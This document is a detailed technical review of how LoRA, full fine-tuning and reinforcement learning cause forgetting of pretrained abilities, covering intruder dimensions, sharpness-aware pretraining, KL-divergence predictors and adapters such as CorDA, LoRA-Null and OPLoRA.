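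Large batches also hurt LoRA's performance more than full fine-tuning's, and raising the rank did not help. But in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines expected this because each attempt at a problem yields only about one bit of information. Ten thousand problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits, while a rank-1 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B has 3 million parameters. These experiments show where the two methods' forgetting could be compared fairly, but none of them tested old abilities.

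### Cases where LoRA forgets more

Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, compared models with equal new-task accuracy. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on six classification tasks and measured its loss on a sample of the pretraining text. Full fine-tuning forgot more than LoRA on every task. This is good evidence that learning less is not the whole explanation, although the tasks are easy by current standards. (For Llama 2 they used the models trained by Biderman and colleagues, so that part of their evidence is not independent.)

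Shuttleworth and colleagues then varied LoRA's learning rate on one of these tasks, MNLI, in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Forgetting rose with the learning rate, while test accuracy showed no such relation. At high rates, LoRA forgot more than their full fine-tuning baseline. Changing LoRA's scaling constant also changed forgetting without affecting accuracy on the new task. They trace the forgetting to "intruder dimensions", strong new directions in the fine-tuned weights.

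LoRA also did worse when RoBERTa was trained on six tasks in a row. Each task used a new adapter, which was added to the model's weights before the next task began. At every LoRA rank, the model forgot earlier tasks faster than it did with full fine-tuning, and it forgot them fastest at the lowest ranks. By the second task, the frozen matrix was no longer the pretrained one, and each further task added another change of rank r.

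Ahmad, Zheng and Cao (2026), in *On Catastrophic Forgetting in Low-Rank Decomposition-Based Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, ran a similar test on image classifiers. They trained two sizes of vision transformer, ViT-Base and ViT-Large, on birds, satellite images of land use, natural scenes and sports, in that order. They tested LoRA and PiSSA, both at rank 8, along with LoRETTA, which builds its adapters from chains of small tensors, and WeGeFT, which keeps each update within the space spanned by the pretrained weights.

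They define the forgetting of a task as its best accuracy before the last stage of training minus its accuracy at the end, and average this over the first three tasks. Adding three quarters of that average to the average final accuracy over all four tasks gives the "peak accuracy", which is the average of the best scores on the first three tasks and the final score on the last. It measures how well each method had learned the tasks before forgetting. All figures are in percent or percentage points.

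| Method | Forgetting, ViT-Base | Peak accuracy, ViT-Base | Forgetting, ViT-Large | Peak accuracy, ViT-Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 7.4 | 98.3 | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| LoRA | 14.9 | 98.0 | 2.3 | 98.4 |
| PiSSA | 20.9 | 96.9 | 23.4 | 98.3 |
| LoRETTA | 7.2 | 98.0 | 3.4 | 98.1 |
| WeGeFT | 7.5 | 97.9 | 2.9 | 98.2 |

On ViT-Large, all five methods reached peak accuracies within 0.3 points of each other, but their forgetting ranged from 2.3 to 23.4 points, so differences in how much they learned cannot explain differences in how much they forgot. PiSSA forgot the most on both models, which fits the evidence against training the largest singular components. LoRA forgot twice as much as full fine-tuning on the smaller model but a third as much on the larger one.

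Ahmad and colleagues suggest that a small update space forces different tasks to share directions, so that they interfere. This fits their finding that LoRA on ViT-Base forgot less as its rank increased. It fits the LoRETTA result poorly, because LoRETTA trained only 57,000 parameters to LoRA's 313,000 and forgot half as much. It also doesn't explain why LoRA beat full fine-tuning on ViT-Large. The learning rate may partly explain that result, since the paper lists one rate per method and LoRA's 0.001 could have suited ViT-Large better than ViT-Base. The paper also doesn't report how much results varied between repeated runs.

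LoRA can forget more than full fine-tuning after a single task too. Quercia and colleagues found this on one image collection, where ImageNet accuracy fell by 6.62 points with LoRA and 5.30 with full fine-tuning.

### How pretraining affects later forgetting

Watts and colleagues found that the pretrained model itself can matter a great deal. They start from an approximation for small weight changes. If Δ is the total change to the weights, the rise in the pretraining loss is roughly

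½ × ‖Δ‖² × κ

where ‖Δ‖ is the length of the change and κ is the curvature of the pretraining loss in that direction. A change of length 2 where the curvature is 0.1 costs 0.2. A change half as long costs just as much where the curvature is 0.4. A method can therefore move the weights less and still cause as much forgetting.

Nobody knows during pretraining which direction later fine-tuning will take, so Watts and colleagues tried to lower the curvature of the loss in general. Their main tool was sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each step, SAM moves the weights a short way in the direction that raises the loss, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights. This favours solutions where the loss stays low nearby.

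They pretrained small language models of 20 to 150 million parameters and fully fine-tuned them at many learning rates, which let them estimate the frontier properly. One 60-million-parameter model was pretrained on 192 billion tokens, either ordinarily or with SAM, and then fine-tuned on code. At the same new-task loss, fine-tuning raised the pretraining loss by 0.5 after ordinary pretraining and by 0.1 after SAM, which is 80% less forgetting. Before fine-tuning, the SAM models were no better than the others and sometimes slightly worse. A higher peak learning rate during pretraining and a shorter period of lowering it at the end also reduced forgetting.

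The approximation usually overestimated the damage, especially after long pretraining or at high fine-tuning learning rates. It still plausibly explains the gains, since curvature along the fine-tuning path was lower in the SAM models.

At a larger scale, Watts and colleagues trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model already trained on 4 trillion tokens, on 50 billion more with either SAM or the usual optimiser. SAM reduced later forgetting by 31% on MetaMathQA, 22% on another mathematics set and 35% on a set of instructions. They conclude that SAM brought no improvement on text about music, although they claim gains on all four datasets earlier in the paper.

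With ordinary pretraining, the small models became more fragile as they saw more tokens. If large models behave the same way, results from Llama 2 may understate how much current models forget, because today's leading models are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to Thinking Machines. Watts and colleagues did not test adapters, so it is unclear whether a flatter starting point helps LoRA as much as full fine-tuning.

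### Low rank, frozen weights and the size of the update

Biderman and colleagues also counted the components needed to account for 90% of the squared size of the weight change from full fine-tuning on raw code. Even at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, this number was 10 to 100 times a typical LoRA rank, and it grew with further training. In one query matrix of width 4,096, it was above 1,500.

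The high rank of the changes made by full fine-tuning is weak evidence of what the model needed to learn, so it doesn't show that full fine-tuning forgets more because it changes so many directions. Biderman and colleagues point out that adding slight random noise to a matrix produces a similar spectrum, and that a low-rank solution might exist even if training doesn't find it. Their optimiser, LionW, may also have raised the rank. It keeps only the sign of each weight's update, which can turn a low-rank change into one of much higher rank.

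Comparing ranks at similar levels of learning also gives little evidence that low rank itself protects old abilities. In continued pretraining on code, rank 64 reached 19.6% on HumanEval after 20 billion tokens, with 62.6% on the old abilities. Rank 256 did better on both after 8 billion tokens, at 20.8% and 63.0%. On MetaMathQA, rank 64 did better on the old abilities, with 60.8% against 59.9% for rank 256, at nearly equal GSM8K scores. Rank mainly limits how much the model can learn, and models that learn more tend to forget more.

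The size of the update is a better-supported explanation for forgetting. *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting In LoRA via Mean-Field Attention Dynamics* (Koubbi, Hernandez and Boussard, 2024) analyses a simplified attention model in which tokens behave like interacting particles and LoRA adds a low-rank disturbance. The results suggest that whether the model keeps its old behaviour depends on two thresholds, one in the size of the disturbance and one in the depth of the network. In this toy model at least, low rank does not prevent forgetting once the update is large enough.

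*Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) reports that ordinary LoRA caused a substantial loss of old abilities, and that penalizing departures from the pretrained model recovered roughly four percentage points. Stronger penalties reduced forgetting further but made learning slower or less complete. Biderman and colleagues had found no such benefit from weight decay in full fine-tuning, but weight decay does not hold the weights near their pretrained values.

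Much of LoRA's apparent protection against forgetting therefore comes from learning less of the new task, most clearly in continued pretraining on code. This can't explain the results on RoBERTa or programming instructions, where LoRA retained more at equal new-task accuracy. Frozen weights are unlikely to be the cause, since LoRA at rank 2,500 closely matched full fine-tuning. Low rank has also shown no consistent benefit once learning is equal. The remaining advantage probably comes from a smaller or less damaging update, which depends heavily on the learning rate, the scaling constant and the stopping point. LoRA can lose this advantage if those settings are poorly chosen, and full fine-tuning may be able to gain some of it through careful tuning.

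## Where fine-tuning and reinforcement learning change the weights

When LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning at equal new-task accuracy, its update has probably done less damage. To find out which changes do the damage, researchers compare the weight matrices before and after training and look for singular directions that moved. They have found strong new directions in LoRA models, and that the strongest pretrained directions hardly move in models trained by reinforcement learning.

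### How to find an intruder dimension

Shuttleworth and colleagues compute the SVD of each matrix before and after fine-tuning. Write xᵢ for the pretrained output directions and yⱼ for one of the fine-tuned ones. They look for its best match:

maxᵢ cos(yⱼ, xᵢ)

The cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. If yⱼ's highest cosine with any pre-trained direction is below a chosen threshold, yⱼ is an intruder dimension. Researchers usually check the ten strongest directions in each matrix, add up the intruders across the model, and repeat the count at many thresholds.

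The old directions of a square matrix already span the whole space, yet a new direction can differ from all of them because it can be an even mixture of many. If it mixes 4,096 of them equally, its cosine with each is 1/√4096, or about 0.016. When an adapter adds such a mixture with a strength above the largest pretrained singular value, an intruder appears near the top of the directions ranked by singular value.

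LoRA produced intruders at ranks up to 256 in the Llama 2 7B models, and consistently at ranks up to 16 in RoBERTa. Full fine-tuning almost never produced one among the ten strongest directions, and neither did LoRA at rank 2,048 on mathematics. On programming instructions, however, full fine-tuning and LoRA had similar numbers of intruders once Shuttleworth and colleagues looked beyond the top ten.

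Higher learning rates produced more intruder dimensions. Holding LoRA's scaling setting α at 8 instead of raising it with the rank also produced more, and they appeared at every rank. Training only B, with A frozen and all its singular values set to one, sharply reduced their number. Shuttleworth and colleagues think multiplying two trained matrices exaggerates the differences in strength between directions. PiSSA also had many intruder dimensions when they ran it on RoBERTa with its default settings.

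### What happens when intruders shrink

In the learning-rate experiment on RoBERTa, the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting had a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 would mean that both put the checkpoints in exactly the same order). The reported p-values imply about 15 checkpoints, several of them from the same training run. Intruders and forgetting both increase as training continues, so anything else that increases, such as the size of the update, could correlate with forgetting just as well. Over about 30 Llama 2 checkpoints, the correlation was 0.59.

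The intruder count also fails when used to compare methods. Fully fine-tuned RoBERTa had almost no strong intruders, yet it forgot more than LoRA on all six tasks. Shuttleworth and colleagues advise choosing the model with fewer intruders when two models do equally well on the new task. Following that advice here would mean choosing the fully fine-tuned model, which had forgotten more.

Their better evidence comes from editing finished models. They took the strongest intruder in each matrix, with strength σ, output direction u and input direction v, and multiplied its strength by a factor λ:

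W_λ = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1)σuvᵀ

Setting λ to 1 changes nothing, and setting it to 0 removes the intruder. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in new-task accuracy, then the percentage change in the forgetting that fine-tuning had caused.

| Model and training data | λ = 0.7 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, duplicate questions, rank 8 | 0.0 / −33.2 | −1.6 / −50.6 |
| RoBERTa, MNLI, rank 1 | −0.6 / −11.0 | −8.3 / −14.5 |
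| Llama 2, MetaMathQA, rank 16 | −2.7 / −28.2 | −15.0 / −46.5 |
| Llama 2, MetaMathQA, rank 256 | +0.5 / −15.5 | −0.1 / −33.3 |
| Llama 2, programming instructions, rank 16 | −0.1 / −13.2 | −1.6 / −37.5 |
| Llama 2, programming instructions, rank 256 | −0.9 / −7.0 | −4.3 / −12.8 |

This is stronger evidence than the correlation because each comparison uses a single trained model, so the data, learning rate and number of steps cannot explain the difference. As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues also shrank a neighbouring pretrained component of similar strength in RoBERTa. This increased forgetting, so weakening an arbitrary strong component does not help.

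Slightly shrinking the whole update would still be a useful control. Shrinking an intruder also brings the matrix closer to its pretrained state, so shrinking the whole update might recover as much old ability for the same loss of accuracy. At rank 1 the two edits are nearly the same, because the update has only one component.

Shrinking the intruders also left much of the forgetting in place. On MNLI at rank 1, cutting them to a tenth of their strength removed only 13.3% of it, slightly less than cutting them to three tenths. The largest reduction in the RoBERTa results was 52%. Some matrices had no intruder to shrink. And σ includes any strength the pretrained matrix already had along u and v, so removing the whole component also removes a little of the pretrained matrix. Shuttleworth and colleagues describe LoRA's forgetting as "vastly localized" to intruders, but their results better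 support the claim that intruders cause part of it, in some cases about half.

### Reinforcement learning and the strongest directions

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate supplied answers, while in RLVR the model writes its own answers and a program rewards the correct ones. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared how far the two kinds of training move the principal components, mostly in published models.

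Researchers measured the angles between the spaces spanned by the top singular directions before and after training, and the change in the singular values relative to their overall size. For example, lowering the largest value of diag(10, 1, 0.1) to 9.9 changes the singular values by about 1% and doesn't rotate the directions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rotated the top directions only slightly and left the singular values nearly identical, while supervised fine-tuning changed both much more. The fairest comparison used two versions of Qwen3-14B-Base that other researchers had trained, one with each method, and that performed similarly on mathematics.

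Zhu and colleagues conclude that RLVR learns "off the principals". A small update would look much the same, though, wherever it pointed. By a theorem they cite from Wedin,

sin(angle of rotation) ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ

Here ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change, and γ is the gap between the last singular value in the top group and the next one down. With a gap of 0.5, a change of size 0.05 can rotate the top directions by at most about 6 degrees, and a change of size 0.25 can rotate them by at most 30 degrees. Showing that RLVR steers updates away from the principal components would require comparing its update with a random update of the same size.

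Zhu and colleagues also looked at individual weights. They rebuilt each matrix from its strongest components and called the largest entries of the result "principal weights". RLVR changed fewer of these than chance would predict, and more of the weights close to zero. Five RLVR runs from the same starting model, on different data, tended to change the same weights. In one block, 55% to 60% of the weights changed by either of two runs were changed by both, compared with 37% to 47% expected by chance.

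Rounding could produce at least part of this pattern. The models store weights in bfloat16, a number format that keeps only two or three significant digits. Neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart near 0.02 and about 0.000008 apart near 0.001, so rounding erases a change of 0.00002 to a weight of 0.02 but not to a weight of 0.001. Principal weights tend to be large, so an update spread evenly over the matrix would appear to leave them unchanged.

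Zhu and colleagues recognise this effect but think it only amplifies the pattern, since the training software keeps its running totals at higher precision. They argue that rounding alone could not favour the same regions so consistently. But rounding depends on the sizes of the pretrained weights, which are the same in every run that starts from the same model, so it would favour many of the same weights each time. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their own training in the more precise float32 format. Performance was identical, but no weights stayed unchanged. Rounding affects the angles and singular values much less, so they are the better evidence.

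### Why RLVR might leave them alone

Zhu and colleagues propose an explanation with three parts, which they call gates. First, each RLVR step changes the model's output probabilities only a little, because the model learns from its own answers. Second, the shape of the pretrained model turns the step towards directions in which the loss curves gently, which lie away from the principal components. Third, rounding hides the smallest changes.

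The first part gives a limit on the size of the update:

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

K is the KL divergence allowed in one step, and μ is a lower limit on how sharply the outputs respond to the weights. Together they limit how far the weights move but not in which direction. The direction depends on the second part, which is the hardest to check. Measuring curvature in a large reasoning model takes too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues use the principal weights as a stand-in for high curvature.

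The same small rotations appeared in Llama 3 models trained with DPO and SimPO, which learn from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. The rotations may therefore not require a model to generate new answers at every step. Light training of any kind might be enough to produce them.

To test the second part, Zhu and colleagues scrambled two layers of Qwen3-4B-Base before training it. In an attention layer, a rotation of the value matrix can be cancelled exactly by a matching rotation of the output matrix. After RLVR, the changed weights in the scrambled layers overlapped with those from an ordinary run no more than expected by chance, while the overlap in the other layers stayed high. They take this as strong causal evidence that the pretrained geometry steers the updates.

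But a rotation keeps every singular value the same and only rewrites the principal components in new coordinates. Even if training had changed exactly the same components as before, the changes would have appeared in different entries of the matrix. The test shows that the pattern of changed weights depends on the coordinates, but it can't show whether updates avoid the principal components.

The scrambling changes nearly all the numbers in two matrices and turns many of their singular directions, yet the model gives the same output for every input. Movement along a direction therefore does not prove that the model lost any knowledge there, which limits every comparison in this section. A small movement can also do a lot of harm if old inputs have large components along that direction, as the activation-weighted cost shows.

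In a more direct experiment, Zhu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with some of its weights frozen. When they trained only the half of the weights with the highest principal scores, the model moved slowly away from its starting behaviour and learned worst. It did about as well as when they trained all the weights if they trained only the non-principal and near-zero ones, about 70% of the total. This is useful evidence about where RLVR can learn, but weak evidence about forgetting, because they scored the models only on mathematics.

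### PiSSA and MiLoRA under reinforcement learning

If RLVR works best away from the principal components, PiSSA should suit it poorly. Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA on the same small model at three ranks and three learning rates, for 200 steps each. PiSSA gave no clear gain over LoRA, and at the higher learning rates its training often collapsed early. A test on Llama 3.2 3B gave the same result.

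Zhang and colleagues ran longer experiments for their 2026 paper on orthonormal starts, in which the starting directions are perpendicular to each other and have length one. They also tried two adapters of their own. Both start B at zero, as LoRA does. One fills A with the strongest input directions of the pretrained matrix and the other with the weakest, without their singular values. The scores are averages over five sets of mathematics problems.

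| Adapter | Starts from | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | Random A, zero B | 62.4 | 30.4 |
| PiSSA | Principal components | 4.6 | 24.7 |
| MiLoRA | Minor components | 51.7 | 26.7 |
| LoRA-RLPO | Principal input directions in A, zero B | 65.0 | 36.0 |
| LoRA-RLMO | Minor input directions in A, zero B | 63.8 | 32.4 |

PiSSA failed almost completely on the smaller model, even though the learning rate fell steadily during training. On the 7B model, its GSM8K score averaged 55.6%, with a standard deviation of 44.0. Two runs near 81% and one near 5% would give those figures, so the low average may come from a single collapsed run, like the failures Quercia and colleagues seem to have had on LLaMA 2.

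Zhang and colleagues' settings may have made collapse more likely. They multiplied the product of each adapter's two matrices by two, whereas the original PiSSA and MiLoRA papers used a factor of one. Both methods might do better with gentler settings, although Zhu and colleagues found no advantage for PiSSA at lower learning rates either.

LoRA-RLPO is evidence against the idea that principal directions are themselves wrong for RLVR. It starts from the same input directions as PiSSA, and its A matrix stayed close to them throughout training, yet it remained stable without collapsing and had the highest average on both models. Its lead over LoRA on the smaller model is within the variation between runs, so it may not be better than LoRA. Zhang and colleagues conclude that learning in the principal directions is fragile rather than harmful, and that PiSSA's singular values are one cause of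 its problems.

The theory behind the new adapters is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on how far LoRA can end up from full fine-tuning, which contains the factor

‖I − A₀ᵀA₀‖₂

They show that this factor is at least 1 and that an orthonormal A₀ reaches that minimum, but many other choices do too. Setting A₀ to zero also gives 1, even though the adapter would never learn if B₀ were zero as well. LoRA's usual random start also gives 1 at these ranks, because the squared singular values of A₀ stay below 2. The formula therefore gives no reason to prefer an orthonormal start, so any evidence for one has to come from the experiments.

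Zhang and colleagues report that Yin and colleagues, in a 2025 evaluation, attributed MiLoRA's failure to a start so close to zero that training soon pulled the update towards the principal components. Zhang and colleagues reply that the starting product is not negligible, and that LoRA is stable even though it starts at exactly zero. Their measurements support the first point. In three layers of the smaller model, the 16 weakest singular values averaged between 0.46 and 1.73, depending on the matrix. The length of each row in MiLoRA's starting A matrix is the square root of one of these values, so the rows are typically about 0.7 to 1.3 long, similar to the random rows in LoRA's.

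None of these experiments measured old abilities. Zhang and colleagues track the KL divergence between the model being updated and the version that generated the latest answers, which detects unstable steps but doesn't measure the total distance from the pretrained model.

### Predicting forgetting from the outputs

Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, by supervised fine-tuning and by reinforcement learning, with dozens of settings for each. They then measured the models' old abilities on six unrelated benchmarks, including MMLU and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained by reinforcement learning kept much more of their old abilities. The researchers found the same pattern in a robot-control model trained to pick up a can.

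They found that one number predicts forgetting under both kinds of training:

E[ KL(π₀ ‖ π) ], averaged over inputs from the new task

Here π₀ denotes the pretrained model's output probabilities and π the fine-tuned model's. The same divergence forms part of the forgetting loss, but Shenfeld and colleagues compute it on the new task instead of on old text, so an engineer can track it during training without any old data.

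The paper's closest study of this used a small network that sorts handwritten digits into odd and even. For a picture of a 4, any even digit counts as correct. Suppose the pretrained network gives "4" a probability of 0.6, "0" a probability of 0.1, the other even digits 0.1 in total and the odd digits 0.2 in total. The network could become perfectly accurate by dropping the odd answers and scaling up the rest. Its divergence from the pretrained network would then be 0.22, measured from the new model to the old one as in the paper's theorem. If the training labels always said "0", it would be just as accurate, but the divergence would be 2.30. Reinforcement learning tends towards the first solution because it reweights answers the network already gives, whereas supervised fine-tuning fits whatever labels it is given.

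The table gives the share of the variation in forgetting that a simple curve explained in this small network, for several possible predictors.

| Predictor | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| KL divergence on the new task, old model to new | 96% |
| KL divergence on the new task, new model to old | 93% |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 58% |
| Weight change weighted by importance to the old task | 58% |
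| Change in hidden activations | 52–55% |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 34% |

For the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation.

As with the intruders, an intervention provides better evidence than the correlation. Shenfeld and colleagues worked out which correct labels would keep the small network closest to its old outputs, and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot less than it did under reinforcement learning. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on answers from a model trained by reinforcement learning also caused no more forgetting than reinforcement learning. So the choice of target answers mattered more than the training algorithm.

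The benefit of reinforcement learning seems to come from training on the model's own answers rather than from being told which answers are wrong. On the chemistry questions, a version trained only on the model's own correct answers behaved much like the full method. SimPO, which uses wrong answers but takes them from another model, behaved like supervised fine-tuning.

The divergence does not rule out an explanation based on weight directions, because the weights determine the outputs, and a change in a harmful direction could cause both a large divergence and a lot of forgetting. The table includes no measure of individual singular directions, so Shenfeld and colleagues did not compare their predictor with intruder dimensions or with rotation of the principal components. They acknowledge that they cannot explain why a large shift on the new task disrupts old knowledge.

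The predictor might also miss some of the damage from LoRA. For a single training input x, a step of full fine-tuning changes the layer's response only to inputs with a component along x. LoRA's first step changes the layer's response to inputs with a component along A₀ᵀA₀x, which can point in almost any direction. With 16 random directions in a space of 4,096, only about 0.4% of the step's squared size lies along x. The rest can change the response to old inputs while hardly affecting the response to x, although a varied set of training inputs would reveal more of this change.

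One could check this with the models that Shuttleworth and colleagues edited. Shrinking the intruder dimensions in those models reduced forgetting and barely changed accuracy on the new task. If it also reduced the divergence on the new task, the two explanations are consistent. If the divergence stayed the same, the intruder dimensions were causing forgetting that this divergence does not capture.

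## Methods that keep the update away from pretrained knowledge

MiLoRA chooses its starting components by the size of their singular values, not by how much the model relies on them for old inputs, and it doesn't confine the adapter to those components after the first step. Newer methods address one or both weaknesses. CorDA and LoRA-Null choose the adapter's directions by running sample text through the model. OPLoRA, SCLoRA and one version of LoRA-Null constrain the adapter throughout training.

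### Ranking components by how much old inputs use them

Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *CorDA*, rank components by a combination of strength and use. Their method has five steps:

1. Run sample text through the pretrained model. To protect factual knowledge, they use 256 questions from NQ Open, a collection of factual questions.
2. For each weight matrix W, collect the inputs it receives as the columns of a matrix X and compute the activation covariance, C = XXᵀ.
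3. Take the SVD of the product: WC = UΣVᵀ.
4. Undo the multiplication so that the pieces add up to the original matrix: W = UΣVᵀC⁻¹.
5. Start a rank-r adapter from the r pieces with the smallest values in Σ, and freeze the rest.

The two-by-two matrix from the start of this report shows how CorDA differs from MiLoRA. The matrix has strength 10 along the input (1, −1) and strength 2 along (1, 1). If C is 1 along the first direction and 100 along the second, the singular values of WC are 10 × 1 = 10 and 2 × 100 = 200. CorDA therefore freezes the component with strength 2 and trains the one with strength 10, while MiLoRA would do the opposite.

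CorDA gives common inputs more weight than the activation-weighted squared change in outputs does. If C were 16 along (1, 1) instead of 100, deleting the weaker component would disturb the old outputs by 2² × 16 = 64, and deleting the stronger one would disturb them by 10² × 1 = 100. CorDA would score the two components 2 × 16 = 32 and 10 × 1 = 10, so it would freeze the weaker one, even though deleting it disturbs the old outputs less. Taking the SVD of W times the square root of C would match the activation-weighted measure.

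The fourth step needs the inverse of C, which doesn't exist if the samples miss some input directions entirely. Yang and colleagues therefore add a small positive number to the diagonal of C and keep increasing it until the inverse is accurate enough. *TaRA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses a similar fix for a newer starting point that also takes gradients into account.

Yang and colleagues checked the ranking by deleting the 1,024 lowest-ranked components from every matrix in LLaMA 2 7B. With plain SVD, perplexity on Penn Treebank, a collection of news text, rose to 763. With CorDA's ranking, it stayed close to the original model's. The samples for C came from the same collection as the test text, which helps CorDA's result, but the gap is large enough to show that a component's singular value is a poor guide to whether the model needs it.

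### Weight strength and activations compared

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned LLaMA 2 7B on MetaMathQA at rank 128, changing only how they chose the components. They tested its factual knowledge on NQ Open and TriviaQA. All scores are percentages.

| Components ranked by | Trained | TriviaQA | NQ Open | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | None | 52.5 | 15.0 | – |
| No ranking (LoRA) | Zero start | 44.2 | 1.9 | 42.7 |
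| Weights alone | Largest (PiSSA) | 39.7 | 1.0 | 51.5 |
| Weights alone | Smallest | 39.9 | 4.2 | 43.3 |
| Weights and WikiText-2 inputs | Smallest | 42.9 | 7.2 | 43.0 |
| Weights and TriviaQA inputs | Smallest | 44.6 | 8.9 | 44.8 |
| Weights and NQ Open inputs | Smallest | 44.3 | 9.4 | 44.6 |

The two rows with GSM8K scores of 43.3 and 43.0 give the fairest comparison, because those models learned equally well. Ranking components by WikiText-2 inputs instead of by weights alone kept three more points on each factual test, with reported spreads below half a point. This is good evidence for choosing components by how much the inputs use them, even when the sample text isn't made up of questions.

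Questions worked even better, and the choice of question set made little difference, so the protection carries over from one set of factual questions to another. On TriviaQA, though, even the best version only matched ordinary LoRA.

In this comparison, changing the ranking also changes the size of the starting factors. Under the published formula, doubling the amount of sample text doubles C. The product BA stays the same, but B grows by a factor of √2 and A shrinks by the same factor. This changes the training steps, so some of the difference in forgetting could come from scale rather than the ranking.

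CorDA's advantage over LoRA was also smaller on newer models. After mathematics training, CorDA scored 3.6 points higher than LoRA on NQ Open with LLaMA 2 13B, but only 0.9 points higher with both Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B. Like MiLoRA, CorDA controls only the adapter's initialization, so training can still move the adapter into the frozen directions.

### Starting where old inputs are weakest

Tang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LoRA-Null*, leave the strength of the weights out of the choice of input directions. They look for the null space of the old inputs, meaning the directions that those inputs never use. Their method also collects 256 samples from NQ Open, but it takes the SVD of the input matrix X itself. It keeps the r input directions along which X is weakest as the columns of a matrix N. The adapter then starts from the part of W that acts on those directions:

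BA = WNNᵀ

The two factors come from an SVD of WNNᵀ, and the rest of W stays frozen. At the start, A maps every sampled input to almost zero (AX ≈ 0).

The first version, v1, trains both factors. Its protection can weaken from the first step, because the gradient for A is a combination of the new task's inputs. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, A moves towards directions that the old inputs use.

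The second version, v2, freezes A and trains only B. AX then stays close to zero, so the adapter's output on the sampled inputs also stays close to zero, whatever values B takes. Freezing A also removes the term B₀B₀ᵀG from the first-step formula. That term let MiLoRA's adapter act on inputs along frozen components.

Tang and colleagues prove that v2 leaves a layer's output "approximately invariant" on the sampled inputs. How close the approximation is depends on two quantities:

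‖ΔWX‖ ≤ s × ‖ΔW‖

Here the norms are Frobenius norms, and s is the largest of the r singular values of X that the method treats as zero. If s were zero, v2 would protect the sampled inputs perfectly. But 256 samples of up to 1,024 tokens can supply over 260,000 input vectors, which may well span all 4,096 dimensions. In that case, s is small but not zero, so a large enough change to B can still do damage.

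The results show that the approximation is loose in practice. After mathematics training, v2 scored 9.8% on NQ Open, the source of its own samples, compared with 18.8% for the original model. (Yang and colleagues report 15.0% for the same original model, so scores are comparable only within one paper.)

The table shows results for two models, with every adapter at rank 128. Each cell gives scores on TriviaQA, NQ Open and the new task (GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for code). LoRA-FA also freezes A, but at random values.

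| Method | LLaMA 2 7B, mathematics | Llama 3 8B, code |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.5 / 18.8 / – | 63.3 / 13.8 / – |
| LoRA | 46.0 / 1.2 / 43.0 | 60.2 / 11.6 / 45.3 |
| MiLoRA | 47.0 / 3.7 / 41.5 | 62.2 / 14.9 / 47.0 |
| CorDA | 49.0 / 7.2 / 41.5 | 61.2 / 12.6 / 50.8 |
| LoRA-FA | 45.0 / 3.1 / 35.6 | 62.8 / 15.9 / 40.4 |
| LoRA-Null v1 | 50.0 / 8.0 / 44.4 | 61.4 / 12.7 / 48.8 |
| LoRA-Null v2 | 51.0 / 9.8 / 39.7 | 61.8 / 12.8 / 45.7 |

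On LLaMA 2, methods that use activations clearly retain more pretrained knowledge. MiLoRA and CorDA reached the same GSM8K score, but CorDA kept two more points on TriviaQA and 3.5 more on NQ Open. LoRA-Null v1 scored higher than both on all three tests. LoRA-FA did much worse than LoRA-Null v2 although both freeze A, so freezing A is not enough by itself.

The ranking changes when Llama 3 is fine-tuned on code, with MiLoRA keeping more factual knowledge than CorDA or either version of LoRA-Null. At rank 244, LoRA-Null-v2 and MiLoRA had almost the same HumanEval score, 47.2%, but LoRA-Null-v2 scored lower on both factual tests. The differences are small, since even LoRA lost only about three points on TriviaQA. MiLoRA scored higher on NQ Open than the original model, which suggests that the test partly measures how well a model formats its answers.

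After mathematics training, LoRA-Null v1 again scored higher than MiLoRA on TriviaQA, by 1.9 points on Llama 3 8B and 2.8 points on Llama 3.2 3B, and slightly higher on GSM8K. Choosing directions by use therefore has the better record after mathematics training, but it doesn't do better for every model and task.

### Projecting the update off the strongest directions

Another approach starts from MiLoRA's premise that the principal components hold the essential knowledge, but protects them throughout training. It uses orthogonal projection, which removes the part of a vector that lies along chosen directions. Researchers used this method against forgetting before LoRA existed. Orthogonal gradient descent, from 2020, removes from each training step the part along gradient directions that mattered for earlier tasks.

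Xiong and Xie (2026), in *OPLoRA*, apply projection to the adapter. Let Uₖ and Vₖ hold the output and input directions of the k strongest components of W. OPLoRA freezes W, trains B and A as usual, and uses the update

ΔW = (I − UₖUₖᵀ) BA (I − VₖVₖᵀ)

The left projection removes the part of the adapter's output along the top output directions, and the right projection removes the part of its input along the top input directions.

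A single projection would not be enough. Take W = diag(10, 1, 0.1) with k = 1, and suppose that training tries to add a single entry of 2:

```
Left projection only        Right projection only

( 10   0   0   )            ( 10   0   2   )
(  0   1   0   )            (  0   1   0   )
(  2   0   0.1 )            (  0   0   0.1 )
```

Used alone, the left projection allows the first change. The input (1, 0, 0) used to give (10, 0, 0) and now gives (10, 0, 2), so the layer responds differently to its strongest input direction. The right projection alone allows the second change, in which the input (0, 0, 1) now adds 2 to the strongest output direction. With both projections, the first row and first column can't change. The leak in the earlier MiLoRA example was entirely in that row and column, so OPLoRA would have blocked it.

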